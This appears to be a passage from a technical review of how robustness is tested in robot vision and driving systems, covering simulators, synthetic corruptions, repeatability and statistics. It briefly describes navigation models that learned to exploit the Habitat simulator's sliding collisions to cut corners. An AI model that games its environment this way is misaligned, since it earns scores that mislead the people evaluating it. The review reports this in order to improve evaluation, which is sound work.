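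No single picture contains all this information, because the leaf covers a different part of the object each time. But the pictures don't have to come from a closed loop. If the robot always swayed the same way, another computer could combine the recordings just as well. Swaying becomes active viewing when the robot does it in response to leaves blocking its view. Bimber explains how movement can help, but doesn't give success rates or a comparison with a robot that stood still, so we can't tell from this example how much it helps.

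### Controls for active viewing

A robot that can move doesn't necessarily use movement to see better. ROBUSTNAV's object-finding robot could look again from another position, yet a cracked lens reduced its performance more than the classifier's. Even when a moving robot does well, the reason may be a better controller or more images.

*Active Visual Perception* therefore recommends comparing a robot with several simpler ways of choosing views:

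| Comparison | How it chooses views | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | keeps the same viewpoint or route | whether changing the view helps at all |
| Random | picks views at random | whether the choice of views matters |
| Uniform | spreads views evenly | whether a routine scan would do as well |
| Greedy | picks the view with the largest immediate benefit | whether planning further ahead helps |
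| Oracle | uses information hidden from the robot | how much room for improvement remains |

In an invented example with the blurred television, a robot that stays in the doorway identifies the correct side of the room in 60% of trials. A robot that takes three random views succeeds in 82%, and one that chooses its three views succeeds in 85%. Of the 25-point gain from active viewing, 22 points come from having more views of any kind and 3 from choosing them. An experiment that compared the active robot only with the fixed one would attribute all 25 points to the robot's choices.

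All these robots should use the same vision network, and the random one should get as many views as the active one. The tester should also measure how good the views are, for instance by recording how much of the television is visible before and after each move. If success rises but the views are no better, something other than better views caused the improvement.

Time, distance and energy need separate figures because another look can add to each. A robot with a five-second limit may do better to act on a 90% chance of being right than to take two more seconds to raise it to 95%. *Active Visual Perception* recommends basing the decision to stop on whether another view would help the task.

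The Active Vision Dataset partly supports these comparisons, which fixed recordings can't. It contains real photographs and depth measurements from many connected positions inside buildings, so a policy can choose which neighbouring position to see next. A tester could add the same blur to every photograph and then compare fixed, random and chosen views on the same images. The policy could still go only where someone had taken a photograph, and it could not collide with anything.

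## How closely the tests resemble real conditions

Researchers usually use "ecological validity" to mean that a test resembles real life, but the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something narrower, the correlation between a clue that reaches the senses and the fact it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains his idea with an observer who guesses people's ages. If grey hair correlates strongly with age, it has high ecological validity as a clue. Brunswik used a separate term, cue utilization, for the correlation between grey hair and the observer's guesses, which can be strong even if the clue is poor, or weak even if it is good.

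The car's falling speed helped the camera-free network Ego-MLP do well on recordings. In Brunswik's terms, this cue has high ecological validity while a human is driving, but much less once the network controls the speed.

Brunswik also proposed representative design to make results hold outside the laboratory. Psychologists sample their subjects from a population, and he thought they should sample situations the same way. *Keep it real*, a paper on experimental control in neuroscience, contrasts this with "systematic design", in which the experimenter picks a few variables and sets them by hand. Brunswik objected that this can create combinations that don't occur naturally. ImageNet-C is a clear case of systematic design. It adds snow to every photograph, including those taken indoors, and has as many snowy images as foggy ones.

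Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that psychologists now use "ecological validity" for stimuli, tasks, settings and results alike, and seldom say what they mean by it. The problem is older than the term. In the late 19th century, Edward Thorndike studied how cats escape from boxes, and his critic Mills objected that cats in small enclosures can't behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the particular conditions they care about. For a robustness test, that means asking four separate questions:

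1. Do the images affect the system as images from its own camera would?
2. Do the faults occur as often, and in the same combinations, as in use?
3. Is the task the one the system will have to do?
4. Do the system's actions have the consequences they would really have?

### Artificial and real bad weather

Researchers can check artificial weather against photographs of real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did this with segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. The models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The team tested them on Cityscapes images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which shows similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The table gives the Pearson correlation between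 the models' scores on the two sets:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicts scores in real snow well, although the two look different to a person. Artificial frost predicts scores in real fog better than artificial fog does. How realistic a corruption looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it can stand in for a real condition. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

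Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather, though they also warn that single corruptions can fail as substitutes. Their conclusion goes too far for fog, where a correlation of 0.349 means artificial-fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in real-fog scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same group with 76 segmentation models, again finds that artificial corruptions can stand in for real changes. It also tested 61 object detectors, but only on artificial corruptions, so it doesn't show that the same is true of detection.

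For image classification, Taori and colleagues (2020) came to a much less encouraging result. They found little transfer of robustness from artificial damage to natural differences between photographs. The two results can both be right because they answer different questions. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a better model tends to score higher on any set of images. Taori and colleagues looked for gains beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Four invented models show how this works (accuracy in per cent):

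| Model | Clean images | Artificial damage | Natural change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| D, trained on noisy images | 70 | 50 | 50 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.85, so a buyer choosing among finished models could use the artificial test as a substitute for natural change. A developer who trained a model for the test could easily be misled, because D's extra training gained it 10 points over B on artificial damage and nothing on natural change. The test's usefulness also depends on the kind of change, since one of its 15 corruptions imitates snow but none imitates a chair photographed from an odd angle.

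Even real photographs don't show how often each condition occurs. Suppose system A succeeds 95% of the time in clear weather, 70% in rain and 40% in fog, and system B succeeds 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. If the three conditions are weighted equally, A averages 68% and B averages 77%. If they are weighted for a place with 90% clear weather, 9% rain and 1% fog, A averages 92% and B averages 89%. A tester may still want to weight fog above its frequency, because a crash in fog can kill someone, but should then explain that the weights reflect harm.

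### A simulator with the wrong walls

Segmentation is also only part of driving, and in these tests the model's output doesn't steer a car. Simulator tests include steering, but the simulated effects can differ from what would happen on a real road.

For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and rebuilt it in Habitat, a navigation simulator. Nine navigation models drove the same routes in the real room and in the copy, for 810 runs in total. The real half took 40.5 hours, and the simulated half can run in under a minute. The team measured agreement with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, their name for the Pearson correlation between the models' real and simulated results.

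With the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between success rates in the Habitat simulator and on a real robot was only 0.18. Almost all the models were nearly perfect in the simulator, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The models had learned to exploit how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, so it could cut corners, but the real robot stopped on contact.

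Turning off the sliding raised the correlation to 0.844. The images stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from making collisions more realistic. On a score that includes path length, the change also reduced the number of model pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order from 9 to 5 out of 36.

Kadian and colleagues tried to make the simulation more realistic by adding random errors to the robot's movements, based on measurements of real robots, but simulated and real results agreed best without them. They suspect that the error model didn't match conditions in their room. The 0.844 figure is probably a little too high for other uses of the simulator, because they chose the settings that worked best for these nine models in this room.

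### Matching the arm and the picture

A robot arm handles objects, so small differences in movement can decide whether it succeeds. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for testing policies trained on data from real robots. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's recorded path. To make the simulated images resemble real ones, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

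One new measure of agreement between simulated and real results is the mean maximum rank violation. A violation occurs when the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, and its size is the difference between their real success rates. The score is the average of each policy's largest violation.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time in real conditions. If the simulator swaps the ranks of the best two, the policies' largest violations are 5, 5 and 0 points, which average to a score of 0.033. If it swaps the worst two, the violations are 0, 45 and 45 points, and the score is 0.30. Rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is far more serious.

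These are the results for six policies on three kinds of task with one robot:

| Way of judging the policies | Average correlation with real success | Average rank violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action error on recordings | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Simulator with varied appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Simulator with matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The open-loop measure does far worse than either simulator, and matching the appearance gives the best result. But matching only part of the scene can give worse results than no matching. In a test with three policies that opened and closed drawers, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm, and fell to 0.050 once the arm matched as well. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that visual inconsistencies in the scene disturb the policies. With only three policies,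 one changed ranking can produce a difference this large.

### Does the same damage hurt in both places?

A simulator may rank policies correctly and still be wrong about which visual changes harm them. SIMPLER did well in a small test of this with two policies. Moving the camera or changing the tabletop's texture did much more harm than new lighting or extra objects, both in simulation and in reality. New patterned tabletops lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in the simulator.

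Tests in the simulator also suggested that the policy Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the appearance of the robot's own arm. Li, Hsu and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance dropped more than a rival policy's, as in simulation.

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, compared more kinds of change. They 3D-printed the objects from four simulated tasks and varied the colours, textures, sizes, lighting and camera position both in simulation and in the real world. The two sets of results had an R² of 0.614, meaning that a straight-line fit to one accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other (a correlation of about 0.78). Pumacay and colleagues describe the comparison as a check of "ecological validity", using the term in yet another sense.

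Agreement between simulation and reality depended on the type of change. R² was 0.94 for the colour of the table, but only 0.46 to 0.52 for the table's texture, the camera position and the colour of the object the arm handled. Averages can hide such disagreements. With a new table texture, average success rates in simulation and reality were less than 5% apart, though results for individual tasks matched only moderately. Each of these values is based on a dozen points at most. The comparison used two networks of the same design, one trained in simulation and one on the real arm, so some of the differences may come from training.

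The successor benchmark, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement between simulation and reality on absolute success, with an R² of 0.49 across 35 combinations of task and condition, each tested in 20 real trials. Retention agreed better, differing by an average of 12.3 percentage points. That is close enough to identify a disastrous change, but not to tell which of two moderately harmful changes is worse. The experiment used only one kind of policy, so it can't show whether the simulator would identify the most robust of several.

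### Correlations above 0.9

Papers on newer simulators report very high correlations between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its picking tasks with 752 picking tasks from RoboArena, a project that ranks robot policies by real trials, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96. The correlation is also positive for opening and closing tasks, but less certain because there are fewer real episodes. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of policy on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), which generates its images with a neural network, reports 0.989 for eight policies.

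These correlations show how well the simulators rank policies, mostly on images without added corruption, so they don't show whether a simulator accurately reproduces the effects of blur or camera delay. Even the best evidence on perturbations is much weaker. In *LIBERO-VPro*, for instance, a delayed camera did less harm than a missing one on the real arm, but more harm in simulation with the same policy.

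A high correlation can come mainly from the gap between weak and strong policies, as with the NAVSIM scores. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. It recommends rank-based measures, including SIMPLER's rank violation, for choosing between policies.

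Simulators can also help track one policy through training. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) simulates soft objects such as toys and rope. One toy-packing policy peaked after 5,000 training steps and was clearly worse by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the real robot. For some other policies, the simulator matched the real trend but not the real success rate. Some of that gap may be chance, because each saved version of a policy had only 16 to 27 episodes.

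### Rebuilding a street from a recording

Driving researchers can get realistic images by building the simulator from a recorded drive. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on camera images from about 20 seconds of driving to render the street from new positions. The driving system plans a path from the rendered images, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of the car computes its next position. The network then renders the view from there, and the loop repeats.

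Ljungbergh and colleagues modelled their tests on European crash-avoidance tests. They placed another car in the way so that the two cars would collide in about four seconds unless the driving system reacted. Without an added safety step, UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs and VAD in 92.5%.

Poor images could have caused these crashes, so the team compared detection scores on real and redrawn images of the original route. UniAD's score barely changed, from 0.490 to 0.489, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. UniAD could usually detect a stationary car in the road but planned badly. In that scenario, a simple rule that braked whenever UniAD's own detector found something close ahead crashed in 9.6% of runs, compared with 87.8% for UniAD's planner.

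The redrawn images are least reliable when the car leaves its recorded path. The cameras passed through the street only once, so after a swerve the network has to draw surfaces from angles that no camera recorded. Ljungbergh and colleagues report visible errors when the car strays far from the path or comes very close to an object, and an emergency swerve can involve both. The errors apparently didn't often prevent the two systems from detecting the other car. At 5 to 15 metres, the systems detected it in 83% to 100% of cases, counting any detection within two metres of its true position.

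The simulator can't draw rain or pedestrians, and the other car never reacts. The simulated car also has no friction or suspension, so the road can't be slippery. A tester who wants rain would have to add it to the redrawn images and then find evidence that artificial rain affects the system as real rain does.

*DriveE2E* avoids the problem of unseen angles by using conventional 3D models of 15 real junctions in Beijing. CARLA can draw these complete models from any position, so a swerve leaves no gaps in the picture, but the images look less like photographs. Roadside cameras recorded the traffic from above, where vehicles hide each other less. The other vehicles still repeat their recorded movements, partly because existing models of reacting traffic can behave erratically at busy junctions.

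### Simulators that generate video

A learned video simulator uses a network to generate the next image from the latest images and the robot's action, then passes that image to the policy. It doesn't need a 3D model. RoboWorld takes only the first view from a real episode and generates everything after that. Its full test of eight policies takes about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

These simulators don't follow a recorded path, but they depend on the videos they were trained on. If a policy makes the robot do something rare in those videos, such as knocking over a cup with its elbow, the network may generate a more familiar outcome instead. Small errors can also build up as the network works from its own images, as seemed to happen when LingBot-VA had only its own predicted images to use.

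*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) finds strong positive correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, though some scores were slightly higher in the simulator. This small bias matters little when one policy is much better than another. It matters more for retention, because a simulator that turns some failures into successes makes a damaged camera look less harmful than it is.

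When adding a corruption such as blur to this kind of simulator, the tester should alter only the images sent to the policy and keep clean copies for the simulator. Otherwise the simulator would generate the next scene from blurred images, which could change the simulated world as well as the robot's view of it.

### Real robots in artificial situations

The four questions get different answers for different tests, including tests with real machines:

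| Test | Images | Faults | Task | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | real photographs, artificial damage | equal amounts of each | naming objects | none |
| ACDC | real bad weather | four chosen conditions | labelling pixels | none |
| ROBUSTNAV | rendered, artificial damage | equal numbers of episodes | finding objects or places | simulated |
| NeuroNCAP | redrawn from recordings | near-collisions only | avoiding a crash | simulated, other car doesn't react |
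| Kadian and colleagues' real robot | real | none added | reaching a point among boxes | real |

Closing the loop gives actions some consequences, but these can be unrealistic, as with Habitat's walls. It does not by itself make the images, the faults or the task more realistic. In Mouse vs. AI, for example, the mouse's movements change what it sees, but it runs on a polystyrene ball in front of rendered scenery.

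A closed-loop test can also be deliberately unrepresentative. NeuroNCAP contains far more near-collisions than ordinary driving does, because waiting for them on real roads would be slow and dangerous. Its results show whether a system can handle an emergency, but they can't be used to estimate an accident rate. Ljungbergh and colleagues say that success in their test is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

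Using a real robot makes the images and collisions real, but the tester still chooses the situations. Kadian and colleagues used tall cardboard boxes because both the camera and the laser sensor could easily detect them, whereas the laser would have had more difficulty detecting the narrow legs of tables and chairs. They say their room is suitable for comparing simulation with reality but not for measuring how well a robot navigates. The real arms in *LIBERO-VPro* likewise faced each fault in ten episodes per task, however rare that fault might be in a warehouse. To estimate how often such an arm would fail in a warehouse, the tester would also need a log of how often the cameras there freeze, lag or go dark.

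## Whether a result can be repeated

On the real arm in *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded in two of ten pick-and-place episodes when the external camera was late. Even if its true success rate were exactly 20%, another ten episodes would produce exactly two successes only about 30% of the time. Whether that makes the result unrepeatable depends on what someone is trying to repeat:

- **The number.** Another person runs the same files and gets the same score.
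- **The measurement.** The tester draws new random starts and gets a score that differs by no more than chance would explain.
- **The conclusion.** Another laboratory, with its own robot and room, finds that the same fault is the worst or the same system is the best.

### Same files, same score

Error rates on a corrupted-image benchmark are easy to repeat. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer ImageNet-C as a download, and two people who run the same network on the same files should get almost the same error rate. Processors may round differently, but this can change the predicted label only when two labels are nearly tied, and the change can't affect the next photograph.

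The code for regenerating the images is also available, but scores on regenerated images can differ from scores on the originals. The fog clouds are random, so each regenerated copy has different ones. These differences average out over ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so new clouds alone would rarely change an error rate by more than 0.6 points.

Compression and resizing are more troublesome because they can change every image in the same way. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed, so a tester who regenerates them without compression, or saves them again with more compression, has made a slightly different test. If a network needs larger pictures, enlarging a noisy photograph also enlarges the grains of noise, while adding the noise after enlarging keeps them fine. Both versions could carry the label "Gaussian noise, severity 3". The 2019 paper doesn't measure how much these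 choices change a score, but a tester can find out by running the same network on both versions.

Repeating the measurement requires new photographs. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, describe an earlier study that rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure and found the ranking of classifiers largely unchanged.

### Why closed-loop scores vary

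A closed-loop test may give a different score when it is repeated. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same seed should produce the same run. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with Driving Scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, where the physics calculations diverged.

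*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identified collisions and the load on the computer as major causes of variation in CARLA. A corruption that causes more collisions may therefore also make the score less repeatable. Traffic is another cause of variation. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed, so two runs with identical settings can have different traffic without the log showing it.

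Some variation comes from the software that controls the car. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical simulation 30 times, and the results varied even without sensor noise. One cause was the program that calculates the car's controls, which doesn't always return the same answer.

Other simulators are more repeatable. Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, using one version of the simulator and one type of graphics processor. On this set-up, the simulator repeated exactly, so any differences between runs came from the robot's policy.

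Starting positions affect a score most when the original test covers only a few of them. In their audit, Jiang and colleagues generated new starting positions for LIBERO with the same program that had produced the original ones. The success rates of three policies, each run for 10,000 episodes, changed by less than a percentage point. They then tried CALVIN, where a robot attempts chains of five tasks. Its official test always puts the blocks in the same places, although the training data has them in many. When the team varied the blocks' positions within the training range, the policy X-VLA completed 459 of 1,000 chains, down from 709.

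Training adds randomness that more episodes can't remove, so comparing one trained copy of each design shows which copy is better, but not necessarily which design is. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trains three copies of each policy it evaluates and reports the spread between copies separately from the uncertainty due to the number of episodes.

On physical robots, the layout of the workspace can matter more than the choice of policy. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on an arm that moves objects between two bins. Changing which side the camera and bins were on shifted one policy's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between the two best policies. A laboratory that tested one policy before such a change and another after it could easily rank them in the wrong order.

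### What ten episodes can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 independent episodes. The success rates reasonably compatible with this result, given by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, run from 44% to 97%, so the robot might fail more than half the time or hardly ever. The lower end is the rate at which 8 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 8 or fewer would.

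Many papers use a simpler formula, where p is the observed success rate and n the number of episodes:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 8 successes in 10 trials, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Physical AI* recommends the exact interval or the Wilson interval when the rate is near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval here is 49% to 94%.

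Halving the margin of error in a success rate takes about four times as many episodes. For a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way with 10 episodes and about 10 points with 100. Arkhangelskiy estimates that a 5-point margin takes about 380 episodes.

Retention is even less certain because both success rates used to calculate it vary. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 clear episodes and 45 of 100 blurred ones, its retention is 50%, with a 95% range of about 40% to 63%.

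Comparing two systems takes more episodes still. Let p and q be their true success rates and m the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

| True success rates | Episodes per system |
| --- | --- |
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
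| 70% and 60% | about 360 |
| 90% and 85% | about 690 |

Robotics experiments rarely include this many trials. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on real robots from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

Simulated tests have more episodes, but the differences between scores are often tiny. When Jiang and colleagues checked claims of a new record on LIBERO, they could prove statistical significance from the published averages for only 19.8% of them. On RoboTwin 2.0, a test for two-armed robots, the share was 73.7%. The other improvements may still be real, but checking many of them would require the result of every episode.

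All these calculations assume independent episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, the robot does several jobs without a reset, so a part dropped in one job may be in the way during the next. Ten runs of ten jobs therefore give less information than 100 independent episodes, and the paper recommends using the run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

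### Giving both systems the same starts

A tester comparing two systems can often use fewer episodes by giving both the same starting positions and the same faults. Some starting positions are easy for any system and others are nearly impossible, so if each system gets its own random selection, one may get more of the easy ones.

When two systems start from the same conditions, only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails show a difference between them. In an example from *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a change to a policy turned 19 simulated failures into successes and 8 successes into failures. If the change made no overall difference, each of these 27 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 5.2% of the time (McNemar's test).

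Matching reduces the number of episodes needed by less when the systems disagree more often. Suppose A alone succeeds on 8% of starts and B alone on 3%, so their success rates are again 5 points apart. The tester then needs about 340 matched starts instead of 690 episodes per system. Arkhangelskiy estimates 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point gap, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly 20% to 50% of starts. Matching helps little when chance during the episode affects the outcome more than the start does.

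Using the same seed doesn't keep two closed-loop runs matched for long. The seed fixes the order of the random numbers, but not what the simulator uses each one for. Suppose the simulator draws a number whenever a pedestrian decides whether to cross. In one run, the car reaches the crossing early, and the 40th number makes the pedestrian wait. In the other, the car slows down in fog, the simulator uses extra numbers for the traffic around it, and the 55th number makes the same pedestrian cross. From then on, the two cars face different events.

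The tester can reduce this problem by giving each pedestrian and each fault its own sequence of random numbers, or by writing the schedule of faults before the episode. But a schedule tied to the clock may black out one arm's camera during the grasp and a slower arm's camera while that arm is still reaching. A schedule tied to the phase of the task avoids this, but then the blackouts happen at different times. Either schedule can be fair to both systems, but the first measures how they handle a blackout at a given time, and the second measures how they handle one at a given phase of the task.

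### Errors that repeat perfectly

Running more episodes can't correct a mistake in the scoring program. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found several such mistakes in Bench2Drive. The benchmark's Driving Score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Its comfort score is the share of one-second segments in which the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) stay within set limits.

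The program treated 20 measurements per second as 10, which doubled the jerk, and compared turning speeds in degrees with limits in radians, which inflated the speeds about 57 times. As a result, moving cars failed almost every segment, and a stationary car passed them all. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD, which were stationary nearly half the time, had the best comfort scores.

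Correcting the calculations lowered the correlation only to 0.66, because the seconds a car spent stuck still counted as comfortable. When the team scored equal stretches of road instead of seconds, the correlation fell to 0.06.

They also found that Bench2Drive's default controller could replace a model's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. This helps a car that drifts off course to return, which can hide the drift that a closed-loop test should reveal. It can also stop a car from swerving around an obstacle.

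Another problem was the distance to that route point. UniAD had trained with points about 5 metres ahead, but in the test they were typically about 65 metres ahead. The table shows Driving Scores on ten routes after the team corrected both problems:

| | Default test | Model's own steering | Own steering and closer route points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
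| Constant speed, no camera | 48.6 | not tested | not tested |

In the default test, a car that ignored its camera and followed the route at 5 metres per second did almost as well as both models. UniAD's fall of more than 33 points is probably too large to be chance. VAD's gain of 7 points might be partly chance, because each of the ten routes counts for a tenth of the score.

Scores can also differ without anyone making a mistake. Bench2Drive accepts two sets of rules, and Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under one and 73.86 under the other. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, VAD leads UniAD by 39.4 to 37.7 under the CARLA v2 rules, but UniAD leads by 45.8 to 42.4 under Bench2Drive's. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On all 220 routes with Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' corrections, VAD leads by 46.2 to 37.6.

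A scene can be faulty too. Bulat and colleagues excluded two scenarios they had built because in one a vending machine fell over as soon as it appeared, and in the other the oncoming cars crashed into each other before the tested car arrived. Their results also show that a score can reward the wrong behaviour even when it is calculated correctly. When two parked cars blocked the road, SimLingo hit them in every run and averaged 52.2 points, while the systems that always stopped averaged 38 to 41.

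### Comparing physical robots

In tests on a physical robot, people set up the scene and often judge success, so their expectations can affect the result. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a way to limit this. The testers did not know which policy was in control. They tried every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement, so a change in daylight was unlikely to favour one policy.

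The operator restored the scene by moving the objects until the live camera image matched an image of the intended start. Each policy got 50 real episodes per task and condition, or 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real episodes and disagreed with the original scorer about whether the policy had succeeded in 2.3% of them. Blind scoring makes such mistakes less likely to favour one policy, though it doesn't prevent them.

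The institute's team could detect many of its effects only by running more episodes than is usual in robotics papers. It warns of a significant risk that the results in many papers are noise. Its own uncertainty intervals apply only to the particular policies it trained and don't account for the randomness of training, which would have been very expensive to measure.

Stopping a comparison once one policy seems clearly ahead can produce a false winner. If a tester runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, two equally good policies will appear different about 19% of the time. A sequential test keeps this risk at 5% by setting stricter thresholds for the repeated checks. The Toyota researchers used one to compare success and failure results. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to other measures of performance.

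Recording how long each success takes also gets more information from each trial. In Arkhangelskiy's experiment, comparing the full distributions of completion times distinguished the policies in two closely matched pairs with 25 to 30 episodes per policy and object, which success rates at a fixed time limit could not do. But the test shows only that two policies differ, and which one ranks higher can depend on the measure used to summarize the results. The policy ACT came first on one reasonable measure and third on another.

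Evaluations shared across sites can test whether a conclusion holds elsewhere. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised tests at seven universities with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chose a scene and a task, and a central server supplied two unnamed policies. The evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starts and recorded which was better. Conditions had to match only within each comparison, so the laboratories didn't have to copy each other's rooms.

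To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 episodes across 612 comparisons. The ranking from the pairs matched the ranking from all the episodes better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The pairs had an advantage, though, because they came from the same tasks and scenes as the full ranking.

Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that this design makes it hard to change one condition at a time. RoboArena can show which policy does better across many rooms, but not how much camera blur contributes to a policy's failures. A site could measure this by running each policy from the same starting state with and without software blur. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also criticises RoboArena for not reporting confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy.

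Another way to reduce the number of real trials is to combine a few of them with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a method for this that is meant to keep the interval valid for the real robot even when the simulator is inaccurate.

### What a report should state

To let others repeat a test of a robot with a damaged camera, the report should state:

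- **Faults:** the code and severity of each fault, which camera it affects, when it starts and ends, and whether that timing follows the clock or the phase of the task.
- **Starts:** how the tester chose them, whether every system got the same ones, and how they differ from the training data.
- **Seeds:** the seeds for training and testing, listed separately, and the number of trained copies of each system.
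- **Episodes:** the number per condition, the time limit, the definition of success, and every excluded episode with the reason. For physical robots, the report should also say who reset the scene, who judged success and whether they knew which system was running.
- **Intervals:** the method, and whether it counts episodes, runs or tasks as independent.
- **Versions:** the simulator, model, controller, scoring rules and processor. For a corrupted-image benchmark, this includes the exact image files and any later resizing or compression.

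The tester should also publish the outcome of every episode, labelled by system, start and fault. Other researchers can then run a paired comparison, or recalculate the scores if someone finds an error in the scoring program.
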